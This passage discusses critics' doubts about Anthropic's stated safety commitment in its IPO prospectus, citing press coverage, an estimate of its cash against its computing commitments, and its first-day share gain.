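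Others doubt the commitment itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the document uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times but also includes a warning that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Such warnings are routine, since no company can guarantee its results. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made a stronger criticism in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

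Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus, but also about $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power. It could survive a pause of several months, but a much longer one would make those commitments hard to meet. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit revenue from the most capable models. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit became costly, Boston 25 News reported.

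Despite the warnings, Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading 17 per cent above the listing price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors may have accepted that Anthropic will sometimes give up profit for safety, or may have decided it seldom will. Either belief could support a high share price until Anthropic announces a long delay.
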